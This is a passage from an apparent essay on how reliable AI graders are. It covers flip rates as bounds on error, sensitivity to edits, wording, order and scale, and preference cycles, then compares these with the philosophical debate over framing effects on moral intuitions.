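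A rating that recovers the 50-trial verdict may still be wrong, since the grader may be wrong in most of the 50 trials. In Sunkavalli's data, differences between runs accounted for only 7.8% of the variance in essay scores. Differences in how harshly the graders marked overall accounted for 16.7%, and departures from a grader's usual harshness on particular essays accounted for another 14.3%. Averaging three independent runs would cut the 7.8% to about 2.6% but leave the other two figures unchanged. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) reports an extreme case in which two small graders repeated their scores exactly on more than 90% of answers but agreed poorly with human raters.

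### What a flip between similar cases proves

A tester can learn something about a grader's accuracy by comparing its verdicts on pairs of similar cases. Suppose the two cases in each pair don't differ in any relevant respect, and each case has one correct verdict, either pass or fail. Both cases must then have the same correct verdict. If the grader passes one and fails the other, exactly one of its two verdicts is wrong. If the flip rate is f, meaning that this happens on a share f of the pairs, then

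average error = f/2 + share of pairs with the same wrong verdict twice

The last term can't be negative, so the average error is at least f/2. With 100 pairs and a flip rate of 30%, at least 30 of the grader's 200 verdicts are wrong, which is an error rate of at least 15%. The tester can work this out without knowing the correct verdict on any case.

The true error rate may be much higher, because the flip rate doesn't count pairs in which the grader is wrong about both cases. If that happens in ten of the 70 steady pairs, it adds 20 errors and brings the rate to 25%.

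The bound also applies only to the average over both versions. If each pair is an original question and a reworded version, all 30 errors in the example could be on the reworded versions. A tester who will use only the original wording therefore can't conclude that 15% of those ratings are wrong.

The bound still holds with more than two possible verdicts if only one is correct, because at least one of two different verdicts must then be wrong. For numerical scores, the size of the gap matters more than whether the score changed. If a grader gives 6 to one version and 8 to the other, its two errors must add up to at least 2 points, whatever the correct score is, so the average error is at least 1. The argument fails if a case has more than one defensible verdict, since a flip between two of them may involve no error.

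In Yagubyan's study, two graders each judged ten questions under two prompt templates, with 20 trials for each combination. The templates asked for the same judgment in different words, although one added step-by-step instructions. The majority verdict differed between templates in five of the 20 grader-question pairs, so if each question has one correct verdict, at least five of the 40 majority verdicts (12.5%) were wrong. The templates may not have caused all five differences, because a grader that is evenly split on a question can produce different majorities in two batches of 20 trials even with the same template. Yagubyan doesn't report how often that happened, so the bound on error is more certain than the estimate of how much the wording matters.

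The same reasoning works for two graders that judge the same case. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini agreed on the majority verdict for 22 of the 29 questions, or 76%. Cohen's kappa was 0.51, about halfway between chance and perfect agreement. In three of the seven disagreements, one grader declared a tie where the other picked a winner. If every question has a correct verdict, at least one grader was wrong in each disagreement, so their average error rate is at least 12%. The disagreements don't show which grader made more mistakes.

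### Edits that should change the verdict

Steadiness is only half of what a tester wants. A grader should keep its verdict when an edit leaves the relevant quality alone and change it when an edit makes a sound answer unsound. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, measure the two separately:

- S is the share of irrelevant edits after which the verdict stays the same.
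- R is the share of relevant edits after which the verdict changes.

S and R are informative only when read together. A grader that always gives the same verdict has an S of 1 and an R of 0, while one that reverses its verdict after any edit has an S of 0 and an R of 1. S is one minus the flip rate used in the earlier bound.

Chen and colleagues tested whether graders notice when a scientific claim goes further than its evidence. For example, if the evidence supports the claim that a method may improve performance in one basin, extending the claim to all basins overstates its scope, and changing "may improve" to "improves" overstates its strength. The test also included irrelevant edits, which changed the formatting, formality or clause order.

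A language model wrote the edits, and a second model from a different family checked that each edit changed only what it was supposed to. Three people then compared the two sentences in each pair with the evidence, without knowing which was the original, and marked whether either claimed too much. They labelled all 478 pairs, and on average two of them agreed about 85% of the time. A relevant edit entered the test only if most of them thought it had the intended effect. This left 246 of 288 relevant edits and 96 of 190 irrelevant ones. The graders came from yet other model families.

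The human check mattered because the checking model had the same weakness that was being tested in the graders. An earlier version of the procedure kept an edit only if this model classified it as widening the claim. The model rejected all 12 strengthening edits that Chen and colleagues had verified, each time identifying the change but classifying it as unimportant. Relying on the model would have left only edits that a model could already detect, making the graders look more sensitive than they were.

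Finding irrelevant edits was difficult. Chen and colleagues planned to include edits that only lengthened a sentence, but the model padded sentences with phrases such as "as is well known", which add a claim that isn't in the evidence. In the first batch, the annotators thought about two thirds of these edits changed how much the sentence claimed. An automatic filter for such phrases reduced that to 11%, but one annotator still thought that describing something more precisely changes what a sentence claims about it. Chen and colleagues excluded both kinds of lengthening edit. A tester who assumed that extra words don't change a claim would have counted some justified changes of verdict as errors.

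Across seven graders, the average S was 0.945 and the average R was 0.319. The graders kept their verdict after nearly all irrelevant edits, but also after about two thirds of the edits that turned a sound claim into an overstatement. S was high partly because Chen and colleagues asked each grader for a graded score and then chose the cut-off between the two verdicts so that S would be at least 0.90. The more important finding is that R was low at that level of S, ranging from 0.093 for Llama 4 Scout to 0.561 for Claude Haiku 4.5.

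Haiku 4.5 was also the least repeatable grader, giving the same sentence the same score only 41% of the time at temperature 0. A noisy grader will sometimes change its verdict after a relevant edit by chance, but noise can account for only a small part of Haiku 4.5's high R of 56.1%, because irrelevant edits changed only 8.3% of its verdicts.

The graders detected some kinds of overstatement more often than others. They changed their verdict on 44.5% of the edits that strengthened a quantifier, such as "some" to "all", but on only 21.0% of those that removed a hedge such as "may". On average, R was 0.383 for edits that widened a claim and 0.262 for edits that strengthened it, and it was higher for widening edits with all seven graders.

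These figures also set a minimum for the graders' error rate. When an edit changes the correct verdict, a grader that gives both versions the same verdict must be wrong about one of them. Its average error rate on such pairs is therefore at least (1 − R)/2, or 34% when R is 0.319. The irrelevant edits alone would have shown only that the error rate was at least about 3%, so someone who tested the graders only with those edits would have had little reason to discount their ratings.

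These results concern one criterion, applied to English sentences, and most of the graders were small, inexpensive models. Stronger models may do better, and graders may be more sensitive to other faults. Chen and colleagues predict that a majority vote over repeated runs would raise S without necessarily raising R, but they haven't tested this. The arithmetic supports their prediction, because if a grader misses an edit on most runs, a majority vote will miss it even more often.

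### Circular preferences

Pairwise verdicts can also conflict across different pairs. A grader may prefer answer A to B, B to C, and C to A. No ranking agrees with all three verdicts, so if the answers have a true ranking, at least one verdict is wrong. The tester can again learn this without a gold label.

Gupta and Kumar looked for such cycles in the verdicts of four graders. They took 30 news articles from SummEval, each with eight machine-written summaries, and had each grader compare every pair of summaries on one criterion at a time. Each article's eight summaries form 56 groups of three, and each group could contain a cycle. A grader that picked each winner at random would produce cycles in 25% of the groups on average, because two of the eight possible outcomes of three comparisons are circular.

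The actual averages were far lower, between 0.8% and 4.1%. But 33% to 67% of the articles had at least one cycle, depending on the grader and the criterion. Both results can hold because one cycle adds only 1.8 percentage points (one in 56) to an article's rate. If half of the articles had one cycle and the rest had none, the average would be 0.9%.

The share of articles with a cycle is therefore a poor measure of how serious the problem is. When Llama 3.1 judged coherence, an average of 0.8% of groups had cycles, and a third of the articles had at least one. Cycles scattered independently at that rate would affect about 36% of articles, so these figures don't suggest that the cycles were concentrated in a few articles. Mistral Small's cycles were more concentrated. Its average for coherence was 4.1%, and cycles scattered at that rate would affect about 90% of articles, but only half had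 any. One article had cycles in 30.4% of its groups, which is more than coin tosses would produce on average. Mistral Small's verdicts on that article don't support a ranking, and the 4.1% average doesn't show this.

Removing the cycles from the rankings didn't help much. Gupta and Kumar reversed the smallest number of verdicts needed to remove every cycle, then compared the resulting order with the one implied by human ratings. For coherence, this order matched the human one better than counting wins did for one grader, equally well for two, and worse for the fourth. They recommend using cycles to find articles that need human attention. For the same purpose, they tested conformal prediction sets, which are ranges of scores designed to include the human score with a chosen probability.

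In the grader's defense, cycles may occur mainly among answers of nearly equal quality. If three summaries are equally good and the grader must pick a winner from each pair, its picks are arbitrary and will form a cycle one time in four. The mistake would then be forcing the grader to choose. Gupta and Kumar's experiment can't rule out this explanation, because their prompt required the grader to answer "A" or "B" and allowed no ties. They suggest that most cycles come from articles whose summaries differ only subtly.

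Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, provide a better test because they let graders call a tie. For each of 650 questions, graders compared six answers in pairs, seeing every pair in both orders. The researchers counted how often swapping the order changed the preference, and how many verdicts would have to change to produce a consistent ranking, which could include ties. In the easy set, the six answers came from models of very different ability, and in the hard set they came from the same model. Inconsistency was about 200% higher on the hard set, as the near-tie explanation predicts. Even with ties allowed, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best graders in the study, gave inconsistent preferences in nearly a quarter of the hard cases.

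Some of that inconsistency may come from differences too small for the grader to detect. A grader might see no difference between A and B, or between B and C, and correctly call both pairs ties. The two small differences could still add up to a visible one between A and C, so that the grader prefers A to C. No ranking, even one that allows ties, fits all three verdicts. Undetected differences can't explain a preference that reverses when the same two answers swap places. Swapping the answers also changed human raters' verdicts on about a third of pairs in complex tasks.

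The near-tie reply is therefore only a partial defense of the grader. If a grader is consistent about answers that clearly differ, a tester can still rely on those verdicts and treat the close ones as undecided. That is enough to separate a strong model from a weak one. It is less useful in training, where the grader often has to choose among several answers from the same model, the situation the hard set imitates.

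Cycles can also arise from several criteria, even when a grader makes no random errors. Suppose three answers rank as follows:

| Criterion | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | A | B | C |
| Clarity | B | C | A |
| Completeness | C | A | B |

A grader that prefers whichever answer wins on more criteria can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, even if it reads every answer correctly and applies this sensible-looking rule every time. The cycle isn't evidence of carelessness, but a developer still can't tell from the verdicts which answer is best.

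This explanation fits Gupta and Kumar's cycles less well, because they asked about one criterion at a time, although a criterion such as coherence may itself have several parts. Feng and colleagues think the graders in their study were less orderly than the rule in the example and changed their criteria from one pair to the next, which they call "situational preference". When they asked graders to write out explicit criteria for a question and use them to judge the answers, preference changes after a swap fell by 16.1%, and violations of a consistent ranking fell by 11.0%. Shifting criteria therefore seem to cause some of the inconsistency, but most of it remained.

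A tester can prevent cycles by using a checklist with fixed weights, because total scores always form a ranking, possibly with ties. The individual verdicts can still be wrong, however, and without cycles the tester has one fewer way to detect the errors.

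## Ratings that depend on wording, order and scale

A tester can also keep the answers the same and change the request, for example by showing the second answer first, rewording the instruction, or asking for a score out of 100 instead of 5. None of these changes makes an answer better or worse, so if the verdict differs, the rating depends partly on how the tester asked.

### Net shift and flip rate

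Such a change can have two effects. The net shift is how far the average rating moves, and the flip rate is the share of verdicts that change. For pass-or-fail verdicts,

net shift = share that go from fail to pass − share that go from pass to fail

flip rate = share that go from fail to pass + share that go from pass to fail

Suppose a grader passes 45 of 90 answers. After the tester rewords the instruction, the grader fails 15 of those 45 and passes 15 that it failed before. The net shift is zero, but 30 of the 90 verdicts have changed, a flip rate of one third. A developer who reports only the pass rate would miss this, but one who selects the passing answers as training examples would find that 15 of the 45 were different.

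Even when the request stays the same, an AI grader's individual verdicts can change between runs while the average score stays nearly the same. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4.1 compare two models' answers to 500 coding and mathematics prompts at temperature 0. GPT-4.1 judged each pair in both orders, and Yorke combined the two verdicts into a win, a loss or a tie. Between the first two runs, 105 outcomes changed, 56 in favour of one model and 49 in favour of the other, but the average score moved by only about one point out of 100.

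This rerun noise also affects comparisons between two versions of a request, so Yorke repeated every version and subtracted the average rerun flip rate of the two versions compared. Criteria that put accuracy first moved the average by only 0.49 points but changed 26.9% of outcomes, 6.7 percentage points more than reruns did. Asking for a verdict without reasoning moved the average by 4.09 points and changed 41.6% of outcomes, 28.2 percentage points more than reruns did. Most of those changes were wins or losses that became ties. That version also dropped several other instructions, so the missing reasoning may not be the cause.

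Yorke chose two models of nearly equal strength, which makes flips more common than they would be between a strong model and a weak one.

### The order of the answers

A tester can isolate the effect of order by showing the grader the same two answers in both orders. Net position bias is how far the first-placed answer's share of wins is from one half. It ranged from 0.002 to 0.192 across the 21 graders in *Reliability without Validity* (2026). The flip rate is the share of pairs for which the grader's preferred answer changes when the order is reversed.

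A model can have almost no net bias towards the first or second item and still often change its choice when their order is swapped. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) had a model compare pairs of items from two political science studies. The model slightly favoured whichever item came second in the first study, and its net bias was close to zero in the second (0.003 on a probability scale). Swapping the order changed the winner at almost the same rate in both studies, 8.8% and 8.5%. Noise can explain only a small part of these changes, since identical requests produced the same winner 98.6% of the time.

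Small graders can be much less consistent. When Feng and colleagues swapped the order within each of 1,120 pairs, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gave inconsistent verdicts on 25.3% of them, a four-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model on 44.4% and Llama 3 8B on 76.2%.

The direction of the bias also varies. In *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 gave order-dependent verdicts on 908 comparisons of SummEval summaries. It chose whichever summary came second in 794 of them and whichever came first in only one. DeepSeek V4 Flash gave only 142 order-dependent verdicts and had a much weaker preference for one position. GPT-4o-mini favoured the second position in this test, by 273 to 27, but in Yagubyan's experiment its majority choice was the first-placed answer on 21 of 29 questions. A tester therefore can't measure a model's position bias on one task and assume it will be the same on another.

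*Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) points out that reversing the order of a pair doesn't necessarily reduce accuracy, because it can correct wrong verdicts as well as overturn right ones. A tester who sees only one order can't tell which verdicts would change.

### The wording of the instruction

Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, tested 25 graders on 880 items with two instructions per item. One instruction might ask whether a statement is "factually correct" and the other whether it is "accurate", with the same two permitted answers. Each grader judged every item twice under each wording. The cost of rewording is then

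agreement between repeats of one wording − agreement between the two wordings

The average loss was 3.4 percentage points for choosing the more relevant of two passages, 4.5 for choosing the better of two responses, 5.7 for factual accuracy and 18.1 for rating a summary's coherence from 1 to 5. A five-point scale leaves more room for small changes, but coherence still had the largest loss when Bellibatlu and colleagues grouped its ratings into two categories.

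These averages leave out any grader that agreed with itself on less than 90% of repeats, because a noisy grader's agreement is already low and a change in wording can't lower it much further. For example, DeepSeek V4 Flash repeated its coherence rating on 67.0% of summaries and kept it across wordings on 61.6%. That drop of about five points is small compared with the average of 18.1, but the grader's rating changed on 38% of the summaries when the wording did.

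In safety testing, rewording can produce a large net shift too. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, collected six models' responses to 400 harmful requests and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 classify them under 12 prompts that shared one definition of harm. The share of DeepSeek V3's responses classed as harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. Some prompts differed in structure or in whether they gave the grader an expert persona, but prompts that differed only in phrasing still produced gaps of up to 20.1 points. Random variation is an unlikely explanation, because Zhang wrote three wordings for each of four kinds of prompt, and the third wording gave the highest rate in all four kinds for five of the six models.

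The effect varied widely by model and type of request. GPT-4.1's rate moved by 2.1 points across all 12 prompts, and DeepSeek V3 was rated the least safe model under every one. The range was 39.6 points for copyright requests and no more than 5.4 for any other category. The harassment rate didn't change at all, but the grader classed virtually no harassment responses as harmful under any prompt, so this is weak evidence of stability.

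Other changes of wording alter few verdicts. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) changed the output format and told a large Qwen 3.5 model to reason first, and 92.0% of the model's 299 verdicts stayed the same. Yagubyan's templates, by contrast, changed the majority verdict in a quarter of cases.

### The order and detail of the criteria

Position within a rubric can also affect ratings. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) compared rankings made with a fixed rubric order to rankings that balanced the order. GPT-OSS-120B had the smallest average order bias of the graders tested, but its top-ranked answer still changed 21% to 38% of the time. Net shift and flip rate differ here too, because an effect that averages out over many answers can still change which one ranks first.

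Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, compared three prompts with different amounts of detail: a bare instruction, a version with brief guidance and examples, and a long version with scoring principles and a reasoning procedure. Ten reasoning models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, decided whether 600 answers to difficult exam questions matched the correct answers, which the prompt supplied. Average accuracy was 96.5%, and the design of the prompt rarely affected it.

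Detailed prompts reduced leniency by 28.9 percentage points. Vaugrante and Hagendorff define leniency as the share of a grader's errors that are wrongful passes. At 96.5% accuracy, a grader makes about 21 errors in 600 verdicts, so the reduction amounts to only about six verdicts. The accuracy figure may also be slightly too high, because for 553 of the 600 items the gold label was the verdict on which at least 90% of the grader designs agreed.

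Detail in the prompt made more difference for a vaguer criterion. When the same models rated the toxicity of sentences, the long prompt reduced the average gap between their ratings and human ratings from 0.21 to 0.12 points on a seven-point scale. Detail hardly mattered for sentiment, on which the human raters agreed more closely.

### The numerical scale

Converting scores to a common range seems to make different scales equivalent. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, tested this by having GPT-5-mini grade the same 2,284 answers on 13 scales, changing only the minimum and maximum in the prompt. They converted each score with

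converted score = 100 × (score − minimum) ÷ (maximum − minimum)

and compared it with the converted score from a 0–5 scale. Across the other 12 scales, 14.2% of ratings moved by more than 10 points and 5.7% by more than 20.

One result closely resembles the invented example of 90 answers. On a test of following instructions, changing the scale from 0–5 to one running from −2.35 to 7.85 raised the average rating by only 0.1 points, but 28.8% of the individual ratings moved by more than 10 points. Kim and colleagues don't report repeating the ratings on the 0–5 scale, so some of this movement may be noise.

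The largest effects came from the grader's tendency to give certain numbers, and noise can't explain them. On the 0–5 scale, the grader gave the maximum to 78.9% of answers. On a scale from 6.2 to 7.2, it gave 58.5% of answers a 7.0, its most common score. A 7.0 on that scale converts to 80 out of 100, so answers that would have received full marks appeared to lose a fifth of them.

Telling the grader to give a fully correct answer the maximum rating helped most where "fully correct" has a clear meaning. For mathematics answers on the 6.2–7.2 scale, the share of ratings that moved by more than 10 points fell from 64.8% to 3.2%. For open-ended requests, that share fell only from 97.1% to 71.6%.

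Ratings differ even between ordinary scales, not just unlikely ones such as 6.2 to 7.2. Changing from 0–5 to 0–10 lowered the average for open-ended answers from 97.4 to 93.3. A developer who changed scale between two releases could mistake the drop for a decline in quality. In the Vaugrante and Hagendorff study, graders using a scale from −3 to 3 overrated toxicity by an average of 0.31 points after conversion to 1–7, perhaps because they treated zero as "neutral" instead of "moderately toxic".

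Comparisons made on a single scale are much safer. Kim and colleagues had GPT-5-mini grade eight models on two benchmarks using six scales, and the ranking of the models never changed. Even a grader whose scores are unstable can order answers fairly well. Gemma 3 4B moved 88.0% of its ratings by more than 10 points when the scale changed from 0–5 to 0.74–1.48, but on the 0–5 scale it had about an 87.5% chance of scoring a correct answer above an incorrect one, counting ties as half. Its scores are some evidence of which answer is better, but very poor evidence that an answer clears a fixed mark.

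### The length and format of the answer

Papers from 2023 and 2024 reported that AI graders favoured long answers, and one of them added a length correction to a popular benchmark. But a correlation between length and verdict doesn't establish a bias, because longer answers may be better. Human annotators also chose the longer response in roughly 70% of usable comparisons in the MT-Bench votes that Bellibatlu and colleagues used. To isolate the effect of length, a tester has to change an answer's length without changing its content, which is difficult because padding often adds claims.

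*Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) presents a software library that automates such tests. One language model rewrites answers, another checks the results, and a person can accept, edit or reject them. The verdict should stay the same when an edit only changes blank lines, spacing or indentation, paraphrases the answer, or makes it longer or shorter. Another edit changes the answer so that the opposite verdict becomes correct. The library also submits identical copies to measure noise in the ratings.

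Dev and colleagues tried it on GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick, with about ten items per test. The table gives the share of verdicts that matched the expected one, averaged over the four graders. PERSUADE consists of student essays scored from 1 to 6, and the other two sets require safety verdicts.

| Test | PERSUADE | HarmBench | FORTRESS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical copies | 37.5% | 68.2% | 83.3% |
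| Layout changes (three tests) | 35.0–52.5% | 50.0–61.7% | 72.5–82.5% |
| Paraphrase | 60.0% | 71.7% | 57.5% |
| Longer version | 42.5% | 76.7% | 65.0% |
| Shorter version | 47.5% | not reported | 72.5% |
| Reversed correct verdict | not run | 63.3% | 50.0% |

Dev and colleagues have weak evidence for their conclusion that layout changes do more damage than paraphrases. On the essays, identical copies scored about as low as the layout tests, so the low layout scores don't show sensitivity to layout. On HarmBench, the layout scores were 7 to 18 points below those for identical copies, but with so few items, one or two verdicts could account for much of the gap. On FORTRESS, paraphrasing did more damage than layout changes.

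The scoring method also does not distinguish sensitivity to an edit from inaccuracy. A grader that gives an essay the same wrong score before and after the edit fails the test, even though the edit did not affect its rating. Comparing the two ratings with each other would separate these faults.

Length had no consistent effect on scores. Longer versions scored higher than identical copies on two of the three sets and lower on the third. Yorke found no statistically reliable link between changed verdicts and the relative length or formatting of the answers. These tests are small, and a particular grader may still reward length, but they don't support the assumption that current graders generally have a strong length bias.

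The graders failed most clearly on edits that should have changed their verdict. On FORTRESS, they gave the expected verdict on only half of the reversed answers. In a separate test, the library edited 16 records of AI agents at work so that each contained a violation. Claude Opus 4.5, which replaced Sonnet 4.5 in this test, missed the violation in five records, and the other three graders each missed it in two.

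### A standard prompt and a severe one

Some wording changes alter the standard the grader applies. In *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to judge research proposals without seeing the experimental results. They extracted 1,099 proposals from papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Using the conference reviewers' soundness scores, they labelled 641 proposals sound and 458 weak, having left out papers with middling scores.

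The standard prompt described what weak and strong proposals look like and asked for a justification and a verdict. The severe prompt told the grader to choose "low" unless the evidence of rigour was clear and compelling, and to prefer "low" when information was incomplete. The table shows the averages for the 12 models and the likelihood ratios calculated from those averages.

| | Standard prompt | Severe prompt |
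|---|---|---|
| Weak proposals passed | 74.0% | 19.9% |
| Sound proposals passed | 91.8% | 36.2% |
| Likelihood ratio of a pass, in favour of "sound" | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| Likelihood ratio of a fail, in favour of "weak" | 3.2 | 1.3 |

Under the standard prompt, a pass is very weak evidence that a proposal is sound, raising the probability from 58%, the share of sound proposals in the collection, to 63%. A fail is considerably more informative because the models rarely failed a sound proposal. Under the severe prompt, a pass is the more informative rating. It raises the probability to 72%, while a fail is weak evidence because the models failed most sound proposals too.

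The models passed about 84% of the proposals under the standard prompt and 29% under the severe one. These pass rates mostly reflect how much proof each prompt demanded, so neither set of ratings is good evidence of how many proposals are sound. The models distinguished sound proposals from weak ones about equally well under both prompts, passing sound ones more often by 18 percentage points under the standard prompt and 16 under the severe one.

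Individual graders reacted in opposite ways to the severe prompt, which the averages do not show. GPT-5.4 was one of the better graders under the standard prompt, with a likelihood ratio of 2.1 for its passes, but under the severe prompt it failed every proposal, so its verdicts carried no information. Claude Opus 4.6 improved under the severe prompt, with the ratio for its passes rising from about 1.4 to 2.4.

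The reviewers had read the full papers, so they may have been reacting to results the models were not given. Ho and colleagues therefore had machine-learning researchers label 327 of the proposals from the plans alone. Judged by those labels, the models still passed 64.8% of the weak proposals under the standard prompt and only 32.5% of the sound ones under the severe prompt.

The models do respond to gross errors. When Ho and colleagues replaced the datasets and metrics in 100 sound proposals with ones from an unrelated field, GPT-5.4's approval rate fell from 77% to 1%. The models seem to lack something closer to Hume's delicacy, the ability to detect a small fault in a plan that otherwise looks competent.

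### When wording is part of the question

The severe prompt changes the grading criterion rather than just rewording the standard prompt. A proposal that doesn't mention its controls could reasonably pass when the grader is asked whether the plan looks rigorous, and fail when the grader must assume the worst about anything missing. Both verdicts could be correct, so a flip between them doesn't show that either is wrong. The evidence against these graders is their error rate on the gold labels.

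The same applies to Yorke's accuracy-first criteria. If one answer is more helpful and the other more accurate, the preference should change when accuracy becomes the main criterion. Some of the changes behind the 6.7-point excess may therefore be correct, so the excess is not an error rate. A grader whose verdicts never changed with the criteria might be ignoring them.

Yorke also added a sentence saying that the task was coding assistance, which was true of 253 prompts and false of the 247 mathematics prompts. The excess of verdict changes over reruns was 2.2 points on the coding prompts, too small to distinguish from zero, and 5.5 points on the mathematics prompts. Because the added sentence was false for the mathematics prompts, a tester should count the changes there as damage from a bad prompt, not as sensitivity to harmless rewording.

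Paraphrasing an instruction should not change the grader's verdict, but it is hard to establish that two instructions are paraphrases. Bellibatlu and colleagues withdrew an earlier version of their benchmark partly because one template reversed the meaning of the answers, so a grader could answer both versions correctly and still count as inconsistent. They now check automatically that both instructions permit the same answers, point in the same direction and use words for the same quality. They concede that these checks can't prove the two instructions call for the same judgment, and no independent reviewers assessed the 40 pairs.

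Zhang's copyright results are harder to classify. The 12 prompts shared a definition of harm as specific, actionable information that enables the harmful behaviour. That definition fits weapon-making instructions better than it fits a loose retelling of a protected text. When a definition doesn't settle a case, a small change of phrasing can lead the grader to a stricter or more lenient reading, and each may be defensible. The tester then needs to decide what counts as harmful and write it into the prompt, because averaging over more wordings would only mix the different readings.

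A tester can separate the two kinds of change before looking at any verdicts by asking people who haven't seen the grader's output whether the same answer could properly receive different verdicts under the two instructions. If they say it could, the instructions differ in meaning, and the tester should choose the one that matches the intended use. If they say it couldn't, any flips beyond the rerun rate count against the grader.

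## How much instability is enough to disqualify a judgment

Every judge is unsteady to some degree, so a tester who finds more flips than the rerun rate explains still has to decide how many are too many. Rawls required steady verdicts but gave no figure. Later philosophers have argued about one in a debate over moral intuitions, which are verdicts people reach about a case without inferring them from other beliefs. "Reliable" there means "likely to be true".

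### Sinnott-Armstrong's argument

In 2008 the American philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong argued against moral intuitionists, who hold that some moral beliefs are justified even if the believer can't infer them from anything else. His evidence was framing effects. For example, people are more willing to divert a runaway trolley from five workmen towards one if the question mentions saving the five than if it mentions killing the one. Demaree-Cotton (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, sets out his argument, which runs as follows:

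1. If people form moral intuitions in circumstances that make them unreliable, and ought to know this, those intuitions need confirmation by inference before they are justified.
2. Where moral intuitions are subject to framing effects, they are unreliable.
3. They are subject to framing effects in many circumstances.
4. People ought to know that premise 3 is true.
5. So in those circumstances, moral intuitions are not justified without confirmation by inference.

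The conclusion is that the intuitions need support, not that they are false. In Pollock's terms, framing effects undercut an intuition without rebutting it.

Sinnott-Armstrong declined to set an exact limit on error, but he thought a belief clearly isn't justified if the believer can reasonably assign it a probability of error "as high as .45".

In 2011 Sinnott-Armstrong added a step to his argument, inferring the probability that a particular moral belief is wrong from the error rate of moral beliefs in general. Hermann (2017), in *Sinnott-Armstrong’s Empirical Challenge to Moral Intuitionism*, describes the analogy Sinnott-Armstrong used. Suppose 60% of the wine sold in California is made there. If all you know about a glass of wine is that you bought it in California, you should give a probability of 0.6 that it is Californian. If you then learn that it came from a shop whose stock is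 99% Italian, you should lower that figure. Likewise, he argued, people who know that moral beliefs are often false should apply the general error rate to each of their own, unless they have evidence that it belongs to a more accurate group. But anyone with such evidence has a basis for inferring the belief, so its justification is no longer independent of other beliefs.

Hermann objects that people don't normally regard their own moral beliefs as they would a wine of unknown origin. This objection doesn't apply to AI grading, because the tester is assessing someone else's verdict and often knows little about it except the grader's record. Hermann also objects that the psychological studies show at most what can interfere with true moral belief, not how often moral beliefs are false. This objection does apply, because a list of things that can distort a grader's verdicts doesn't show how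 often those verdicts are wrong.

### Demaree-Cotton's reply

Demaree-Cotton accepts premise 1 but thinks premise 2 is too strong. A framing effect that changes one judgment in a thousand would hardly make the rest unreliable. Reliability depends on the probability that the frame determined the judgment, meaning that the person would have reached an incompatible one had only the frame been different. Sinnott-Armstrong needed to show that this probability is large, but Demaree-Cotton points out that he assumed it was without calculating it.

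To estimate the chance that framing determines a judgment, Demaree-Cotton compared groups of people who had judged the same case in different frames. In a 1996 experiment by Haidt and Baron, a man selling a car lies to the buyer about a defect. Participants rated how immoral this was if the buyer was a stranger, an acquaintance or a friend. When the stranger came first, 88% rated the lie to a friend as worse than the lie to a stranger, compared with 66% when the friend came first. Demaree-Cotton concludes from the difference that there was a 22% chance that the order determined a participant's judgment, and a 78% chance that it made no difference.

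She applied this method to every suitable study she knew of. Across 30 statistically significant effects, the share of judgments that the frame left unchanged ranged from 60% to 96% and averaged about 80%. She thinks 80% is probably enough for a belief to count as justified until someone finds a reason against it, though she admits her intuition about this isn't strong. She expects everyday moral judgments to be steadier, because most of the studies used difficult dilemmas and research outside ethics has found weaker framing effects on strongly held attitudes.

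*How to Debunk Moral Beliefs* (Kumar and May 2019) poses a similar dilemma for sweeping attacks on moral beliefs. Either the suspect influence is not a main basis for the beliefs, or it is but doesn't make them unjustified. *Do framing effects debunk moral beliefs?* (McDonald, Yin and colleagues 2019) disputes May's low estimates of framing effects and argues that the effects would be a problem even if they were that small.

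### What the 80% figure leaves out

Demaree-Cotton's 22% is a net shift, which equals the flip rate only if nobody's judgment moves against the general trend. In the car experiment, 34% of the friend-first group and 12% of the stranger-first group did not rate the lie to a friend as worse. All of these people might have done so in the other order, so the true flip rate could be anywhere from 22% to 46%.

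The range of possible flip rates can be much wider when there is no net shift. In one of the studies she lists, 46% of people in one group and 48% in the other thought it acceptable to push a man off a footbridge to stop a trolley. She records no framing effect, but those percentages are compatible with any flip rate from 2% to 94%. A rate near the top of that range would be bizarre, but comparing the two groups can't exclude it.

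Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021) argue in *Moral framing effects within subjects* that comparisons between groups can't accurately measure the extent of framing effects. They therefore tested four types of framing effect by giving the same people both framings, and conclude that their results strengthen the case against the reliability of some moral judgments.

The second problem is that an 80% chance of keeping a judgment when the frame changes doesn't make it 80% likely to be true. Andow (2016), in *Reliable but not home free?*, points out that Demaree-Cotton's conclusion confuses the two, because people can be consistently wrong. If changing the frame flips 20% of judgments, this proves an average error rate of only 10%, since one of the two conflicting verdicts may be right. By this measure, the evidence against moral intuitions is weaker than Demaree-Cotton allowed. To prove an error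 rate of 45% from one pair of frames, Sinnott-Armstrong would need a flip rate of 90%.

But 10% is only a minimum, since it leaves out consistent errors. Sinnott-Armstrong's 2011 argument also draws on evidence about emotion, partiality, disagreement and lack of sleep. He needs this evidence because framing effects alone are unlikely to establish the error rate he called clearly excessive.

Several frames may also act on one judgment, as Demaree-Cotton acknowledges. If changing each of three frames has an independent 20% chance of altering the verdict, the chance that at least one of the changes would alter it is 1 − 0.8³, or 49%. The minimum average error rises much less, to about 15% across the original presentation and the three versions that each change one frame. Demaree-Cotton knew of no study that had tested how such frames combine.

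A further problem is that an average hides which verdicts are doubtful. Demaree-Cotton notes that a frame is more likely to have determined a judgment that it favours, but she uses the average because people outside a laboratory rarely know which frames are affecting them. Suppose that nobody in the car experiment moved against the trend:

| Order | Judgment | Share of the group | Chance that the order determined it |
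|---|---|---|---|
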